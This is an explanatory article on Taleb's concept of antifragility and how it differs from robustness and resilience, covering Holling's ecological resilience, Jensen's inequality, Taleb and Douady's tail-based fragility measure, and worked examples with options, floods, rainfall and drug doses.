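# Antifragility: how it differs from resilience and robustness, and whether it applies to cities and societies

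## Fragile, robust, resilient and antifragile: the four words

Antifragility is the property of gaining from disorder, including shocks, errors and volatile conditions. The essayist and former option trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word in 2011 and published a book about it in 2012, *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder*. He proposed it as the true opposite of "fragile", though most people would choose "robust" or "resilient". Engineers and ecologists had been using those two words for decades, in senses that do not always agree with one another or with Taleb's. Much of the argument about antifragility depends on which sense a writer has in mind.

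### The parcel

In *Antifragility*, a short answer to the website Edge's question about which scientific concept would most improve people's thinking, Taleb (2011) argues that the opposite of a parcel stamped "fragile" is one stamped "please mishandle", whose contents would come out of a bad journey better than they went in. Most people give the opposite as "robust" or "unbreakable", but those words describe something like a box of bricks, which needs no stamp because rough handling makes no difference to it. Taleb found no simple word in any of the main language families for things that gain from rough handling, so he coined "antifragile" for anything that on average benefits from variability.

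"Between Damocles and Hydra", the first chapter of the 2012 book, opens with the same parcel, now full of champagne glasses and bound for Siberia. There Taleb adds an argument from best and worst cases. At best, the fragile parcel arrives unharmed. The robust parcel arrives unharmed whatever the carrier does. The full opposite of the fragile parcel is therefore one that, at *worst*, arrives unharmed. He also compares robustness to zero, since the opposite of a positive number is a negative number, not zero.

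No real parcel behaves like that, so Taleb turns to myth for his examples. Damocles, who dines under a sword hung by a single horsehair, is fragile because the hair will eventually break. The Phoenix burns and rises from its ashes as the same bird each time. The Hydra, a many-headed serpent, is Taleb's emblem of the antifragile because it grows two heads for every one cut off.

The Phoenix is an ancient symbol of Beirut, where Taleb grew up. According to legend, the city was destroyed seven times and rebuilt each time. Taleb saw an eighth destruction, when civil war wrecked the old centre, and a rebuilding that he thinks left Beirut in better shape than before. He writes that this goes beyond the Phoenix. But he does not measure "better shape" or ask for whom it was better, so his first example of an antifragile city rests on his own impression as a former resident.

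Taleb had already sorted some two dozen subjects in the same way in his Edge answer, in a table he called the Triad. For the human body, the entries are wasting from disuse (fragile), recovery (robust) and the growth of muscle under load (antifragile). For political systems, they are the centralised nation-state (fragile), small states and vassals under a large empire (robust) and the decentralised city-state (antifragile). Taleb writes that he included only cases where he could find the mathematical signature of fragility or of its reverse. But he does not show the working for each row, and most of the entries are assertions.

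### What option trading contributed

The scheme came out of Taleb's first profession, options trading. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. The holder pays a small fee and can lose no more than that, but gains a lot if the market moves far enough in the right direction. A trader who sells options earns a small, regular income from fees and occasionally takes an enormous loss.

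In *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a lecture at Stanford, Taleb (2013) said he had traded options for 21 years before he noticed, while looking at a teacup, that it was in the same position as an option seller. Thousands of light knocks neither damage nor improve the cup, but one earthquake destroys it. The cup is worse off than the seller, who at least collects fees. To show how much can depend on one event, Taleb presented the 57-year record of a portfolio of options on remote events, in which a single day accounted for between 80 and 99 percent of the variation. A person who sells such options can look clever for years, and Taleb thought that banks had been doing much the same thing before 2008.

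The opposite of the cup's position is that of the option *holder*, who does best when prices swing widely. Between the two is a payoff that stays flat whatever the market does, like the unmarked parcel. The threefold scheme is essentially a trader's picture of three payoffs, which Taleb extended to cups, bodies and states. The option holder and Hydra gain in somewhat different ways, though. The holder earns more on average when prices swing more, without the contract becoming any stronger, whereas Hydra comes out of each fight with more heads.

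### Robustness

"Robust" had a fairly settled meaning before Taleb took it up. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and complexity in biology, describes a system as robust when some function or measured state of it stays much the same as conditions change. The paper adds that the word has no meaning until someone names the function and the conditions. For example, a bridge may be robust to wind but not to floodwater, and it may be robust as a road but not as a monument.

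*The bottom–up approach to defining life* also distinguishes robustness, which preserves a system's function, from homeostasis, which preserves its state. For example, a cell that switches to another nutrient and keeps growing has changed its state but kept its function.

Robustness is harder to distinguish from resilience. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), a monograph that compares usage across disciplines, reports one distinction from control engineering, where robustness deals with uncertainties that the designer anticipated and resilience with unforeseen events and the recovery from them. It also finds that epidemiologists often write "robustness" when they mean resilience, that some engineers do the reverse, and that nobody has precisely mapped the definitions in different fields onto one another.

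### Resilience, from fleas to forests

Resilience has the longer history, and its meaning has changed more. *Resilience and disaster risk reduction* (Alexander, 2013) traces the word to the Latin *resilire*, to leap or rebound, which Pliny the Elder used to describe fleas and frogs. Francis Bacon brought the noun into scientific English in 1625, in a passage on echoes. Thomas Blount's dictionary of 1656 gave it two meanings, to rebound and to go back on one's word. In 1858 the Scottish engineer William Rankine applied it to steel beams. This added a second idea, because a resilient beam survives a load partly by resisting it and partly by bending. Psychologists took up the word in the 1950s. Alexander concludes that its core meaning up to the twentieth century was to bounce back.

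The ecologist C. S. Holling gave resilience a different meaning. Holling (1973) argued in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* that his colleagues were conflating two properties. *Stability* is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. *Resilience* is its ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between its populations. A system can be very resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

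His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the conifer forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had struck since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was extremely rare. An outbreak needs both mature stands of balsam fir and a run of unusually dry years. When these coincide, the budworm escapes control by its predators and kills most of the mature fir, leaving the less susceptible spruce, the birch, and a thick growth of seedlings. Then the insect's numbers collapse and the young fir starts to crowd out the spruce and birch again. Without the outbreaks, the fir would displace them, so the fluctuations maintain the mix of species. Holling called the forest highly unstable, because its populations fluctuate so much, and argued that this instability made it enormously resilient.

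A system can also lose resilience in this sense. A small crater lake in Italy kept its clear, unproductive water while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to oak and fir forest. Then, about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the drainage, and the lake shifted to a different, nutrient-rich state.

Twenty-three years later Holling renamed the pair, which has confused readers since. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling 1996) used *engineering resilience* for roughly what he had earlier called stability: resistance to disturbance and speed of return to equilibrium. *Ecological resilience* is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it changes regime, meaning that different variables and processes come to control its behavior. If the system is a ball in a bowl, engineering resilience is how hard it is to push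 the ball from the bottom and how quickly it rolls back, while ecological resilience is how far someone can push it before it goes over the rim into the next bowl.

Engineering and ecological resilience can move in opposite directions, as Holling showed with the grasslands of east and south Africa. Wild herds grazed them in intense bursts, with rest in between. The bursts held back the more productive grasses, which the animals preferred, and left room for deep-rooted species that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. Output rose and became more regular, but the productive grasses took over and the land lost its protection against drought. The next dry spell could then turn it into scrub, which does not readily revert to grassland. Steady grazing had produced good engineering resilience but poor ecological resilience. Holling was thus arguing sixteen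 years before Taleb's book that a system can weaken without disturbance, and he treated this as a matter of resilience.

### Taleb's middle category

Taleb does not use these distinctions. In the Random House chapter, he groups the robust and the resilient together as items that "neither break nor improve". On the *Antifragile* page of his website, Fooled by Randomness, he defines the resilient as what "resists shocks and stays the same". In the Edge table, the Phoenix and "recovery" are both in the Robust column. This middle category therefore includes both the bricks, which nothing happened to, and the Phoenix, which burned to ash and came back. The difference does not matter for Taleb's purpose, because neither ends up better than it began.

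In *What is stability?*, the philosophers Hansson and Helgesson (2003) set a precedent for grouping robustness and resilience by treating robustness as a limiting case of resilience. *Making Sense of Resilience* (Cañizares, Copeland and Doorn, 2021) explains the reasoning: if resilience is the ability to return quickly to equilibrium, a robust system never leaves it, so its recovery time is zero.

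But that works only for resilience in the strict sense of recovery, which is close to Holling's engineering resilience. The budworm forest changes under shocks and has no fixed state to return to promptly. Cañizares and colleagues therefore describe Taleb's view of resilience as static. They count three concepts in common use: maintenance or recovery, change at the margins, and the capacity to transform. Taleb's "resilient" covers only the first. The management theorist Dave Snowden made a similar complaint in *The “R” words*. He defines robustness as surviving unchanged and resilience as surviving with a continuous identity, and finds that Taleb has largely merged them.

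Taleb uses "resilience" in its most common sense, but writes as though it were the only one. A recent paper, *Resilience* (2026), still begins with the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience, and reports that most sources stress recovery. Wider meanings of the word include adapting and even improving. On these meanings, Snowden counts antifragility as one type of resilience, while Curci and Chiffi (2024), in *Fragility and Antifragility in Cities and Regions*, insist that it is more than an extended form of resilience.

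### Stressor, variation, response function, level

All four words describe how an outcome depends on something that happens to a system. A few plain terms help specify the outcome and the event, and an example from Taleb's Edge answer illustrates most of them. A grandmother can spend two hours in a room at 70°F (21°C), or one hour at 0°F (−18°C) and one at 140°F (60°C). The average temperature is the same, but the second arrangement is worse for her.

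A *stressor* is an event or load from outside that acts on a system. Here the system is the grandmother and the stressor is the temperature. (Mentges and colleagues use "stressor" more widely and include causes inside the system.) A sudden stressor, such as the heating failing in January, is a *shock*. *Variation*, which people in finance call volatility, is how widely the stressor spreads around its average. The temperature does not vary in the first arrangement, and it varies by 70 degrees either way in the second.

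The *response function* is the rule that gives the outcome for each size of the stressor. Mathematicians write it f(x). Here x is the temperature and f(x) is her health at that temperature. Her health is good around 70 and worsens ever more steeply towards the extremes, and this accelerating harm is why variation hurts her even when the average stays the same. A brick in the same room has a flat response function and is robust. A shop that sells fans and heaters would do little business at 70 and a great deal at either extreme, so it would gain from the variation that endangers her.

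The shop example shows why we also need to state the *level*, the scale at which we measure gain or harm, such as a person, a firm, a neighbourhood, a city or a state. Violent temperature swings over a summer harm the grandmother and help the shopkeeper. Whether they help the street depends on how we add up the harm and the gain, and no definition of antifragility specifies how to do that.

The size of the stressor matters as well. If the room drifts only between 68 and 72 degrees, the grandmother is as robust as anyone. Taleb himself says that a thing can be fragile to some events and not to others. A claim that a system is fragile or antifragile is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stressor, the range of sizes, the chosen outcome, and the level at which that outcome is measured.

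## Antifragility as a curved response to variation

Taleb based his formal definition on the accelerating harm that makes temperature swings bad for the grandmother. On a graph with the stressor on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, variation lowers the average outcome where the line bends downwards and raises it where the line bends upwards. This result is more than a century old. The newer and harder mathematics concerns ruin, which an average can hide.

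### The stone and the pebbles

Taleb (2012) retells a story from rabbinical literature in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of his book. A king swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. He calms down, but a king who breaks his oath is unfit to rule, so his adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the son with those.

Suppose that harm is the square of a stone's size, and that the son is hit by stones over ten days. If a stone of size 1 hits him every day, the total harm is 10. If nothing hits him for nine days and a stone of size 10 hits him on the last, the total harm is 100. The average size is one unit a day in both cases, but the more variable schedule does ten times the harm.

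Taleb argues that anything fragile and still intact must respond roughly this way, with small shocks doing less than their proportional share of harm, because small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The earth has about 8,000 tremors a day below magnitude 2, and nobody notices them. If the harm from a fall were proportional to its height, some 9,000 jumps of one millimetre would kill a person just as a thirty-foot fall would, and nobody would survive a few hours of walking about the house.

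That is a good argument against proportional harm, but it does not establish the shape of the curve. It applies equally well to a cup that is unharmed below some force and shatters above it, and to a body that takes proportional damage and heals overnight. The difference matters in practice because the response to milder shocks gives warning of a break only if the curve steepens gradually. The rule also stops applying at the breaking point, since a harder blow does no further harm to a cup that has already shattered.

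A graph of *harm* that steepens upwards is convex. Plotting the *outcome* instead, with better outcomes higher, turns the same graph upside down and makes it concave. From here on, "convex" and "concave" describe graphs of outcomes. Taleb's memory aid is that a convex curve looks like a smile and a concave one like a frown.

### Options and Jensen's inequality

A financial option is a clear example of a convex response. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, oil costs 10 dollars today and someone pays 1 dollar for the right to buy it at 10 dollars next year. If oil then costs 15 dollars, the holder buys at 10 and gains 5, before subtracting the fee. If oil costs 5 dollars, the holder lets the option expire and gains nothing. At a price of x, the payoff before the fee is max(x − 10, 0), the larger of x − 10 and zero.

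If the price of oil stays at 10, the option pays 0. If the price is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the option pays 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. If the price is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the average payoff is 5. The average price is 10 in all three cases, so the gain comes entirely from variation.

A convex payoff improves on average as variation increases, but the holder comes out ahead on average only if the average payoff exceeds the fee. After paying 1 dollar, the holder gains an average of 1.5 dollars when the price will be 5 or 15. When it will be 9 or 11, the average payoff is only 0.5 dollars, so the holder loses an average of half a dollar. The seller's payoff is concave, so it worsens on average as variation increases.

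*Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), which applies these ideas to cancer treatment, points out that only quantitative finance had names for such properties. Traders call an option's sensitivity to volatility "vega" and the curvature of its payoff "gamma".

The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. If f is convex and X is a quantity that varies, then

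average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X).

The inequality reverses for a concave f, and the two sides are equal for a straight line. It holds for a convex f because a straight line can touch the curve at the average of X and lie on or below it everywhere else. Along that line, deviations of X above and below its average cancel, so the line's average height is its height at the touching point. The curve is never below the line, so its average height is at least as great.

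Taleb uses road traffic as an everyday example of a concave response. By his rough figures, adding cars to a highway has almost no effect on travel time until a point where another 10 percent raises it by half. Traffic is then much slower overall with 90,000 cars in one hour and 110,000 in the next than with 100,000 in each. Anyone who plans for the average number of cars will therefore underestimate travel times.

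### Measuring fragility in the tail

Jensen's inequality is about averages, and it applies to curves that bend the same way throughout. But what matters about a teacup or a bank is whether it breaks. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012 preprint, published in *Quantitative Finance* in 2013), Taleb and Douady therefore define fragility by the worst outcomes alone.

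Let X be an outcome that varies, with low values bad, and let p(x) be its probability density. Choose a centre, Ω, such as the normal condition of the thing. The *lower semi-deviation* is

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below Ω.

This is the average shortfall below the centre, with outcomes above the centre counted as zero. Taleb and Douady do not square the shortfalls, as one would when calculating a standard deviation, because the average of the squares is infinite for some distributions with frequent extremes.

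Now choose a stress level, K, well below the centre, which might be the point where the cup breaks or the bank fails. The part of the semi-deviation that comes from outcomes worse than K is

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below K.

*Fragility* at K is the rate at which ξ grows with s⁻, or V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻. It is high if a small increase in ordinary variability greatly increases the harm from disasters.

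For a bell curve with K lying k standard deviations below the centre, V = (1 + k²)e^(−k²/2). At two standard deviations, the tail supplies about 14 percent of the semi-deviation but accounts for about 68 percent of any small increase in it. If the spread rises by 1 percent, the tail beyond two standard deviations grows by 5 percent and the tail beyond three grows by 10 percent. The rarer the disaster, the more a small mistake about everyday variability distorts the estimate of it. This is why Taleb and Douady consider a bridge or a nuclear plant built to withstand loads up to some limit especially fragile to errors about how loads are distributed.

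Fragility is defined at a given stress level, K, so one exposure can be more fragile than another at a mild K and less fragile at a severe one. The quantity s⁻ grows when the whole distribution shifts downwards as well as when it widens, so the measure also reflects a heavier average load.

Taleb and his co-authors go on from this to a much broader claim about a "disorder cluster" of fifteen items, including variability, error, chaos, time and the unknown. Taleb and West hold that whatever gains from one of these gains from all the others. This follows if each item affects a system by changing the spread of the same stressor, but the mathematics does not guarantee that time or turmoil does so in a given case.

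### How a curve creates fragility

Nobody has a probability distribution for the future condition of a particular cup, but it is much easier to find out how cups respond to knocks. Taleb and Douady therefore treat the outcome as Y = f(X), where f is the response function and X is now the source of stress, with low values again being bad. Their transfer theorem compares the fragility of Y with that of X.

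The theorem assumes that f is smooth, rises with x everywhere below the centre, and leaves the centre where it was, so that f(Ω) = Ω. Then Y is more fragile at f(K) than X is at K if, and only if,

∫ w(x) f″(x) dx < 0, taken over all x below Ω.

Here f″(x) is the second derivative, or curvature, of f, and is negative where f is concave. The weight w(x), which Taleb and Douady call the transfer function, depends on K and on how the distribution of X spreads out. The integral adds up the weighted curvature on the bad side of the centre.

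A second theorem shows that if K is far enough out, the weight is positive for all the extreme values and for some distance inside K. A response that is concave over that outer region, and straight from there to the centre, therefore makes Y more fragile than X. For a bell curve, "far enough" means about 1.6 standard deviations. Nearer the centre the weight turns negative, and concavity there has the opposite effect, because it enlarges the middling losses too and V compares the tail with all the losses together. "Fragile means concave" is therefore shorthand, since the proof requires the concavity to be in the tail.

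Taleb and Douady then define *robustness* as an upper bound on fragility. A distribution is b-robust beyond K if V is no more than b at K and at every worse level. The bell curve is 0.68-robust beyond two standard deviations and about 0.11-robust beyond three. A lower number means more robust, and Taleb and Douady accept that deciding what number is low enough is subjective. Their examples include an insured house, whose owner can lose no more than the deductible (provided the insurer stays solvent), and a portfolio with 80 percent in cash, which keeps at least 80 percent of its value in any market crash.

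### Robust does not mean linear

Variation leaves the average of a straight-line response unchanged, but such a response does not reduce fragility in the tail. If f is a straight line, f″ is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero and Y is exactly as fragile as X. Popular accounts often overlook this and equate a straight line with robustness because it lies between a convex response, which is antifragile, and a concave one, which is fragile.

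If someone owns a barrel of oil outright, it is worth 10 dollars on average whether the price stays at 10 or has an even chance of going to 5 or 15. But in the second case the owner has an even chance of losing half the barrel's value, and if the price falls to 1, the barrel is worth 1. A graph of the barrel's value against the oil price is a straight sloping line, so the owner bears the full loss from any fall. Robustness requires a line that goes flat where conditions get bad, so that further deterioration does no more harm.

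Taleb and Douady's paper may have encouraged the mistake, because one remark in it calls an exposure robust over a range if the test finds no curvature there. Their table of payoffs is clearer. It gives the robust type an S-shaped response, convex on the bad side and concave on the good side, so that it levels off at both ends. The rock in everyday explanations is a special case whose response is a horizontal line, both straight and flat.

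The table lists four types. A tail is "fat" if extreme outcomes on that side are relatively likely and "thin" if they are not. The last column adds an example of each type using options on a share.

| Type | Shape of response | Bad outcomes | Good outcomes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, type 1 | Concave on the bad side, convex on the good side | Fat tail | Fat tail | Selling insurance against a crash and buying a bet on a boom |
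| Fragile, type 2 | Concave | Fat tail | Thin tail | Selling insurance against a crash |
| Robust | Convex on the bad side, concave on the good side | Thin tail | Thin tail | Owning the share, insuring it against a crash and selling the gains from a boom |
| Antifragile | Convex | Thin tail | Fat tail, thicker than the left | Buying a bet on a boom |

### Why antifragility takes two measurements

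The top row of the table shows how a position can gain from variation on average and still bankrupt its holder. Suppose a swing of size d is equally likely to bring a gain of 2d² or a loss of d². A swing of 5 brings +50 or −25, an average gain of 12.5. A swing of 10 brings +200 or −100, an average gain of 50. The average gain therefore grows with the size of the swing. But a person with savings of 60 who takes the larger swing has an even chance of going bankrupt and missing any later gains. Taleb and Douady call such a point of no return an absorbing barrier.

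They therefore hold that measuring antifragility takes two figures. The first must bound fragility in the left tail, as in the definition of robustness. The second measures how strongly the good outcomes within a chosen range respond to more spread on the upper side. After an adjustment for scale, this response must be at least as strong as that of the source of stress. Taleb and West sum up the same requirement in the motto "to do well one must first survive" and express it as convexity plus a constraint on the left tail.

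The definition in the 2012 preprint is looser than the idea behind it, because it requires only that *some* bound b exist on the left. A straight-line response to stress with a bell-shaped distribution meets both conditions with b set at about 1.2, though nobody would call it antifragile. The definition excludes such responses only if someone sets a strict enough bound, and the theory does not supply one.

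Later writers have added conditions. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, keeps the test of averages but also requires the system to perform better after a disruption than before it. A fixed curve cannot express this strengthening over time.

### A test with three points

The practical attraction of all this is a test that needs no probabilities. Take the usual size of the stressor, a, and a deviation, d, and compute

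[f(a + d) + f(a − d)]/2 − f(a).

A negative answer means that variation of that size lowers the average outcome, and a positive one means that it raises it. For small d, the answer is close to (d²/2)f″(a), because the slope contributes equal and opposite amounts on the two sides and only the curvature is left. (Taleb and West print this result with a stray minus sign.)

Taleb's worked example is a government budget. It appears in both his paper with Douady and *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to *Antifragile*. A government expects unemployment to average 9 percent and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. But unemployment typically strays from that average by about a percentage point. At 8 percent the deficit would be 75 billion, which is 125 billion less than forecast. At 10 percent it would be 550 billion, which is 350 billion more. The average of the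 two deficits is 312.5 billion, so the forecast is 112.5 billion too low even if unemployment does average 9 percent.

These numbers are invented. They show how large an error the method *could* expose, not how much real forecasts err. The figures for 8 and 10 percent would presumably come from the same econometric model that produced the 200 billion, so if that model has the wrong curvature, the test will too.

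For banks, Taleb and Douady propose calculating the loss in a market fall of 10, 15 and 20 percent. If the loss grows more between 15 and 20 percent than between 10 and 15, losses are accelerating, and the bank probably faces worse, hidden losses in a steeper fall. A conventional stress test uses one scenario, and they cite Dexia, a bank that got into trouble days after easily passing one. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Schmieder, Kinda and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund working paper that Taleb co-wrote, turned the idea into a "second order stress test" for banks and public debt forecasts. The test ranks exposures by fragility, a more modest aim than estimating the chance that any of them will fail.

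Taleb and Douady defend the test by comparing it to a badly marked ruler, which can show whether a child is growing even though it cannot measure the child's height. The comparison is fair as long as the errors at the three points are alike. They also assert that the test outperforms every common measure of risk, but they report no direct comparisons.

The test's weakness is that its result depends on the choice of d. Three gentle taps on a teacup all give the same result, so the test shows no curvature, and the cup looks robust until d is large enough to break it. Taleb and Douady recommend repeating the test with increasingly large deviations. This works well on a computer model of a bank, but less well on anything that exists only once.

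### The exchange with Shermer

In *Creative Resilience*, a November 2012 review of *Antifragile* for *Nature*, the science writer Michael Shermer objected mainly to how Taleb chose his cases. Taleb had argued that size is a handicap in times of stress and suggested that large animals tend to die out quickly. Shermer replied that extinct mammoths and failed companies are easy to find after the fact, while boa constrictors, Apple and Google were doing well. He suspected hindsight and confirmation bias. He also complained that the book had no checklist for companies or countries to follow.

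In a 2013 letter to *Nature*, *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, Taleb answered that Shermer had misdescribed the concept. He described fragility as an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor, and said the link between that acceleration and harm from random events is mathematical, "not derived from empirical data". He wrote that people can measure an item's fragility without its history or statistics, by assessing whether it is accelerating towards harm or benefit. On the checklist, he said the book contained some fifty rules of thumb.

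Taleb is right that variation lowers the average of a concave response, and examples of thriving boa constrictors can't refute that. But Shermer questioned whether large animals and large companies have the response that Taleb attributes to them, which the theorem can't settle. The last step of the method, "Assess whether the item is accelerating", requires an observation about the world for anything outside a contract, and that observation can be wrong.

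Taleb's argument that ten small banks are safer than one large one depends on an estimate. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up a huge hidden position. The bank hurriedly sold about 70 billion dollars of shares and lost about 6 billion. Taleb estimates that a bank a tenth of the size, selling 7 billion, would have lost nothing. If it had lost 600 million instead, the response would have been a straight line and size would have made no difference. His estimate is plausible, since a market absorbs small sales more easily, but the theorem alone does not show that small banks are safer.

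Mathematics alone could not have predicted which kinds of construction project go further over budget as they get larger, but researchers have measured it. Taleb reports research by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, on cost overruns as a percentage of budget. Overruns rise markedly with size for bridges and tunnels, which have to be planned as a single piece. Size has no serious effect on overruns for roads, which crews build in short segments.

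### The same curve can bend both ways

Even a known curve seldom earns a single label. Pharmacologists often describe the effect of a drug with the Hill function, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

effect = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀)/(1 + (C/x)ⁿ).

Here x is the dose, E₀ and E₁ are the lowest and highest effects, C is the dose that gives half the full effect, and n sets how steep the curve is in the middle. For n above 1, the curve is convex at doses below x* = C((n − 1)/(n + 1))^(1/n) and concave above it.

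With the settings that Taleb and West use for illustration (effects from 0 to 100, C = 10 and n = 10), the change comes at a dose of about 9.8. Uneven dosing helps below that point and hurts above it. Two doses of 8 have an effect of about 10 each, while a dose of 6 and a dose of 10 average about 25. Two doses of 12 have an effect of about 86 each, but a dose of 10 and a dose of 14 average only about 73. The drug, the patient and the size of the variation are the same in both comparisons, so whether the response is antifragile depends here on the average dose.

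Researchers can also find the curve experimentally by comparing even and uneven schedules with the same total. Taleb and West cite work on mice with lung cancer in which weekly doses of a drug shrank tumours more than daily doses that added up to the same amount. "Gain" here means the patient's gain, and the sign is reversed for the tumour.

A tumour that mixes drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells is harder to classify. Its overall response is a weighted average of two S-curves, with a plateau in the middle. Taleb and West show that this curve can switch between convex and concave several times as the dose rises.

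A response that keeps rising and stays convex has no ceiling, so any benefit with an upper limit must stop being convex at some point as it rises. Muscle gain, crop yield and city income presumably all have such limits, so "antifragile" can describe only part of the curve for each. Taleb qualifies his rule for the antifragile with "up to a point", and he and West restrict the property to one variable and one range.

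Finding that range requires measurement. Taleb and West say that the response (life expectancy, say, or a hazard ratio) must be as precise as the dose, and that the analysis applies only where the response can be expressed as a number. This condition is easy to meet for a drug but may be hard to meet for a city, where people can disagree even about which outcomes to count.

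## Benefiting from variation and growing stronger are different properties

In the mathematics of convexity, the response function stays fixed. An option to buy oil at 10 dollars still pays out by the same rule after a hundred price swings. A muscle, however, changes under load, so someone who trains with a heavy weight for two months finds the same weight easier at the end.

Taleb calls both things that benefit from variation and things that grow stronger antifragile. In an often-quoted passage of his book, he writes that the antifragile "gets better", and his examples include evolution, good recipes, the rise of cities and bacterial resistance. The convexity definition leaves out this improvement because it describes a fixed response curve.

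Let f₁(x) be a system's response to a shock of size x. The system *gains from variation* if f₁ is convex, because variation in x then raises the average outcome even though f₁ stays fixed. It *strengthens* if exposure to a shock changes its response function to f₂, where f₂(x) is higher than f₁(x), so that it handles the next shock of the same size better. Neither property implies the other.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which tries to explain why capitalism survives its crises, treats growing stronger and benefiting from variation as separate propositions, each derived from different assumptions. The first, "immune memory", is that a known type of shock becomes less likely to bring the system down each time it returns, even if it returns just as often. Suppose the first banking panic has a 10 percent chance of bringing the system down, and each later panic has half the chance of the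 one before. Those chances add up to no more than 20 percent, however many panics follow. The second proposition concerns gain from variation. Owners with limited liability cannot lose more than they put in, which makes the combined value of their claims convex, so by Jensen's inequality variation can raise the expected value of those claims. Real economies may not meet either assumption, and immune memory does not cover new types of shock.

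### A flooded shop

A system can gain from variation even though every shock harms it. Suppose a shop floods once a year, x is the depth of the water in feet, and the outcome in thousands of dollars is

f(x) = x² − 10x, for x from 0 to 5.

One foot of water costs the shop 9, two feet cost 16, three cost 21, four cost 24 and five cost 25. Each extra foot does less harm than the one before, because less stock is left to ruin.

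If the flood is two feet deep every year, the shop loses 16 a year. If dry years alternate with four-foot floods, it loses nothing one year and 24 the next, an average of 12. The average depth is two feet in both cases, so the response is convex and the shop gains from variation. But no flood helps the shop, and it would do best with none. Jensen's inequality compares steady and varying floods with the same average depth, not flooding with no flooding.

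The shop also meets Taleb and Douady's requirement that losses be bounded. Their theorems assume that the outcome rises with x, so the depth has to be counted as a negative number, but the curve stays convex. The usual flood is two feet deep. If the depth varies by one foot either way, the bad year is 5 worse than usual and the good year 7 better. If it varies by two feet, the bad year is 8 worse and the good year 16 better. Each extra foot of variation adds less to the loss and more to the gain, which is the pattern Taleb and Douady require.

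The shop therefore fails their test only if the tolerance for losses is low enough, and they leave that tolerance open. They also exclude "first order variations" from their measure, arguing that people notice and remedy such frequent harms early. The bound therefore guards against ruin, but a stressor that does steady harm can still pass the test. The result also depends on the choice of centre. If the centre is a dry year, no outcome is better, so there is no upside to measure.

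The formula stops at five feet because a large enough shock exhausts any buffer. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda that covers urban infrastructure, points out that no physical system of finite capacity is therefore convex for shocks of every size. Suppose any flood deeper than five feet brings the building down, at a cost of 100. Floods that alternate between one foot and five feet cost an average of 17 a year, less than the 21 for a steady three feet. Alternating between zero and six feet has the same average depth but costs an average of 50 a year.

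### Rain on a dry field

The reverse case is a stressor that always helps but works best when it is steady. Let x be the inches of rain that fall on a dry field in a week, and let the crop's growth that week be f(x) = √x. Every inch helps, though each helps less than the one before. Two inches every week give growth of about 1.41 a week. Alternating between no rain and four inches gives the same average rainfall, but growth alternates between 0 and 2, which averages only 1 a week.

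Evidence that a dose of something helps is therefore not evidence that varying the dose helps more. If hardship improved someone's character, for instance, it would not follow that uneven hardship would improve it more than steady hardship.

The field can also grow stronger without its response to rain becoming convex. Suppose one wet season deepens the roots, so that growth from then on is 1.2√x. The crop does better with any amount of rain, but steady rain is still better than variable rain. Two inches every week gives growth of about 1.70, while alternating between zero and four inches averages 1.2.

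### Static things and dynamic systems

Taleb's scheme groups the robust and the resilient together, between things that are harmed by disorder and things that gain from it. Blečić and Cecchini (2020), in *Antifragile Planning*, separate the two by whether a thing has internal mechanisms for reacting to what happens to it. They call a contract or a bet *static* because it has none, and a city *dynamic* because it has many. Combining this distinction with Taleb's three categories gives six.

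| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain is possible | Antifragile bets and contracts | Antifragile systems |
| Neither harm nor gain | Robust objects, bets and contracts | Resilient systems |
| Harm is possible, gain is not | Fragile objects, bets and contracts | Fragile systems |

Blečić and Cecchini treat robustness as a limiting case of fragility because a fragile teacup and a robust brick are both static and differ only in how hard a blow it takes to break them. They treat resilience as a limiting case of antifragility, with zero or small gains, because resilient and antifragile systems both react to shocks and differ in how much they gain. Hansson and Helgesson had instead linked robustness to resilience because they were comparing how quickly things return to normal, whereas Blečić and Cecchini compare what goes on inside them.

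The matrix separates option contracts from cities, but "gain" means different things across its top row. An antifragile contract pays more on average when conditions vary, while an antifragile system may adapt or grow stronger. A firm that holds options and also learns from its mistakes could do both. Blečić and Cecchini count something as antifragile if it *can* gain from some disturbances, and as fragile if it can only lose. With no water as the starting point, the shop is therefore fragile, because every flood harms it, and the field is antifragile, because rain helps it, which is the opposite of how Jensen's inequality classifies them.

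The "Lindy effect", which Blečić and Cecchini place in the static column, fits neither meaning well. It is the idea that a book still in print after fifty years will probably last another fifty. Surviving that long gives people better evidence of how durable the book was all along, but it does not change the book.

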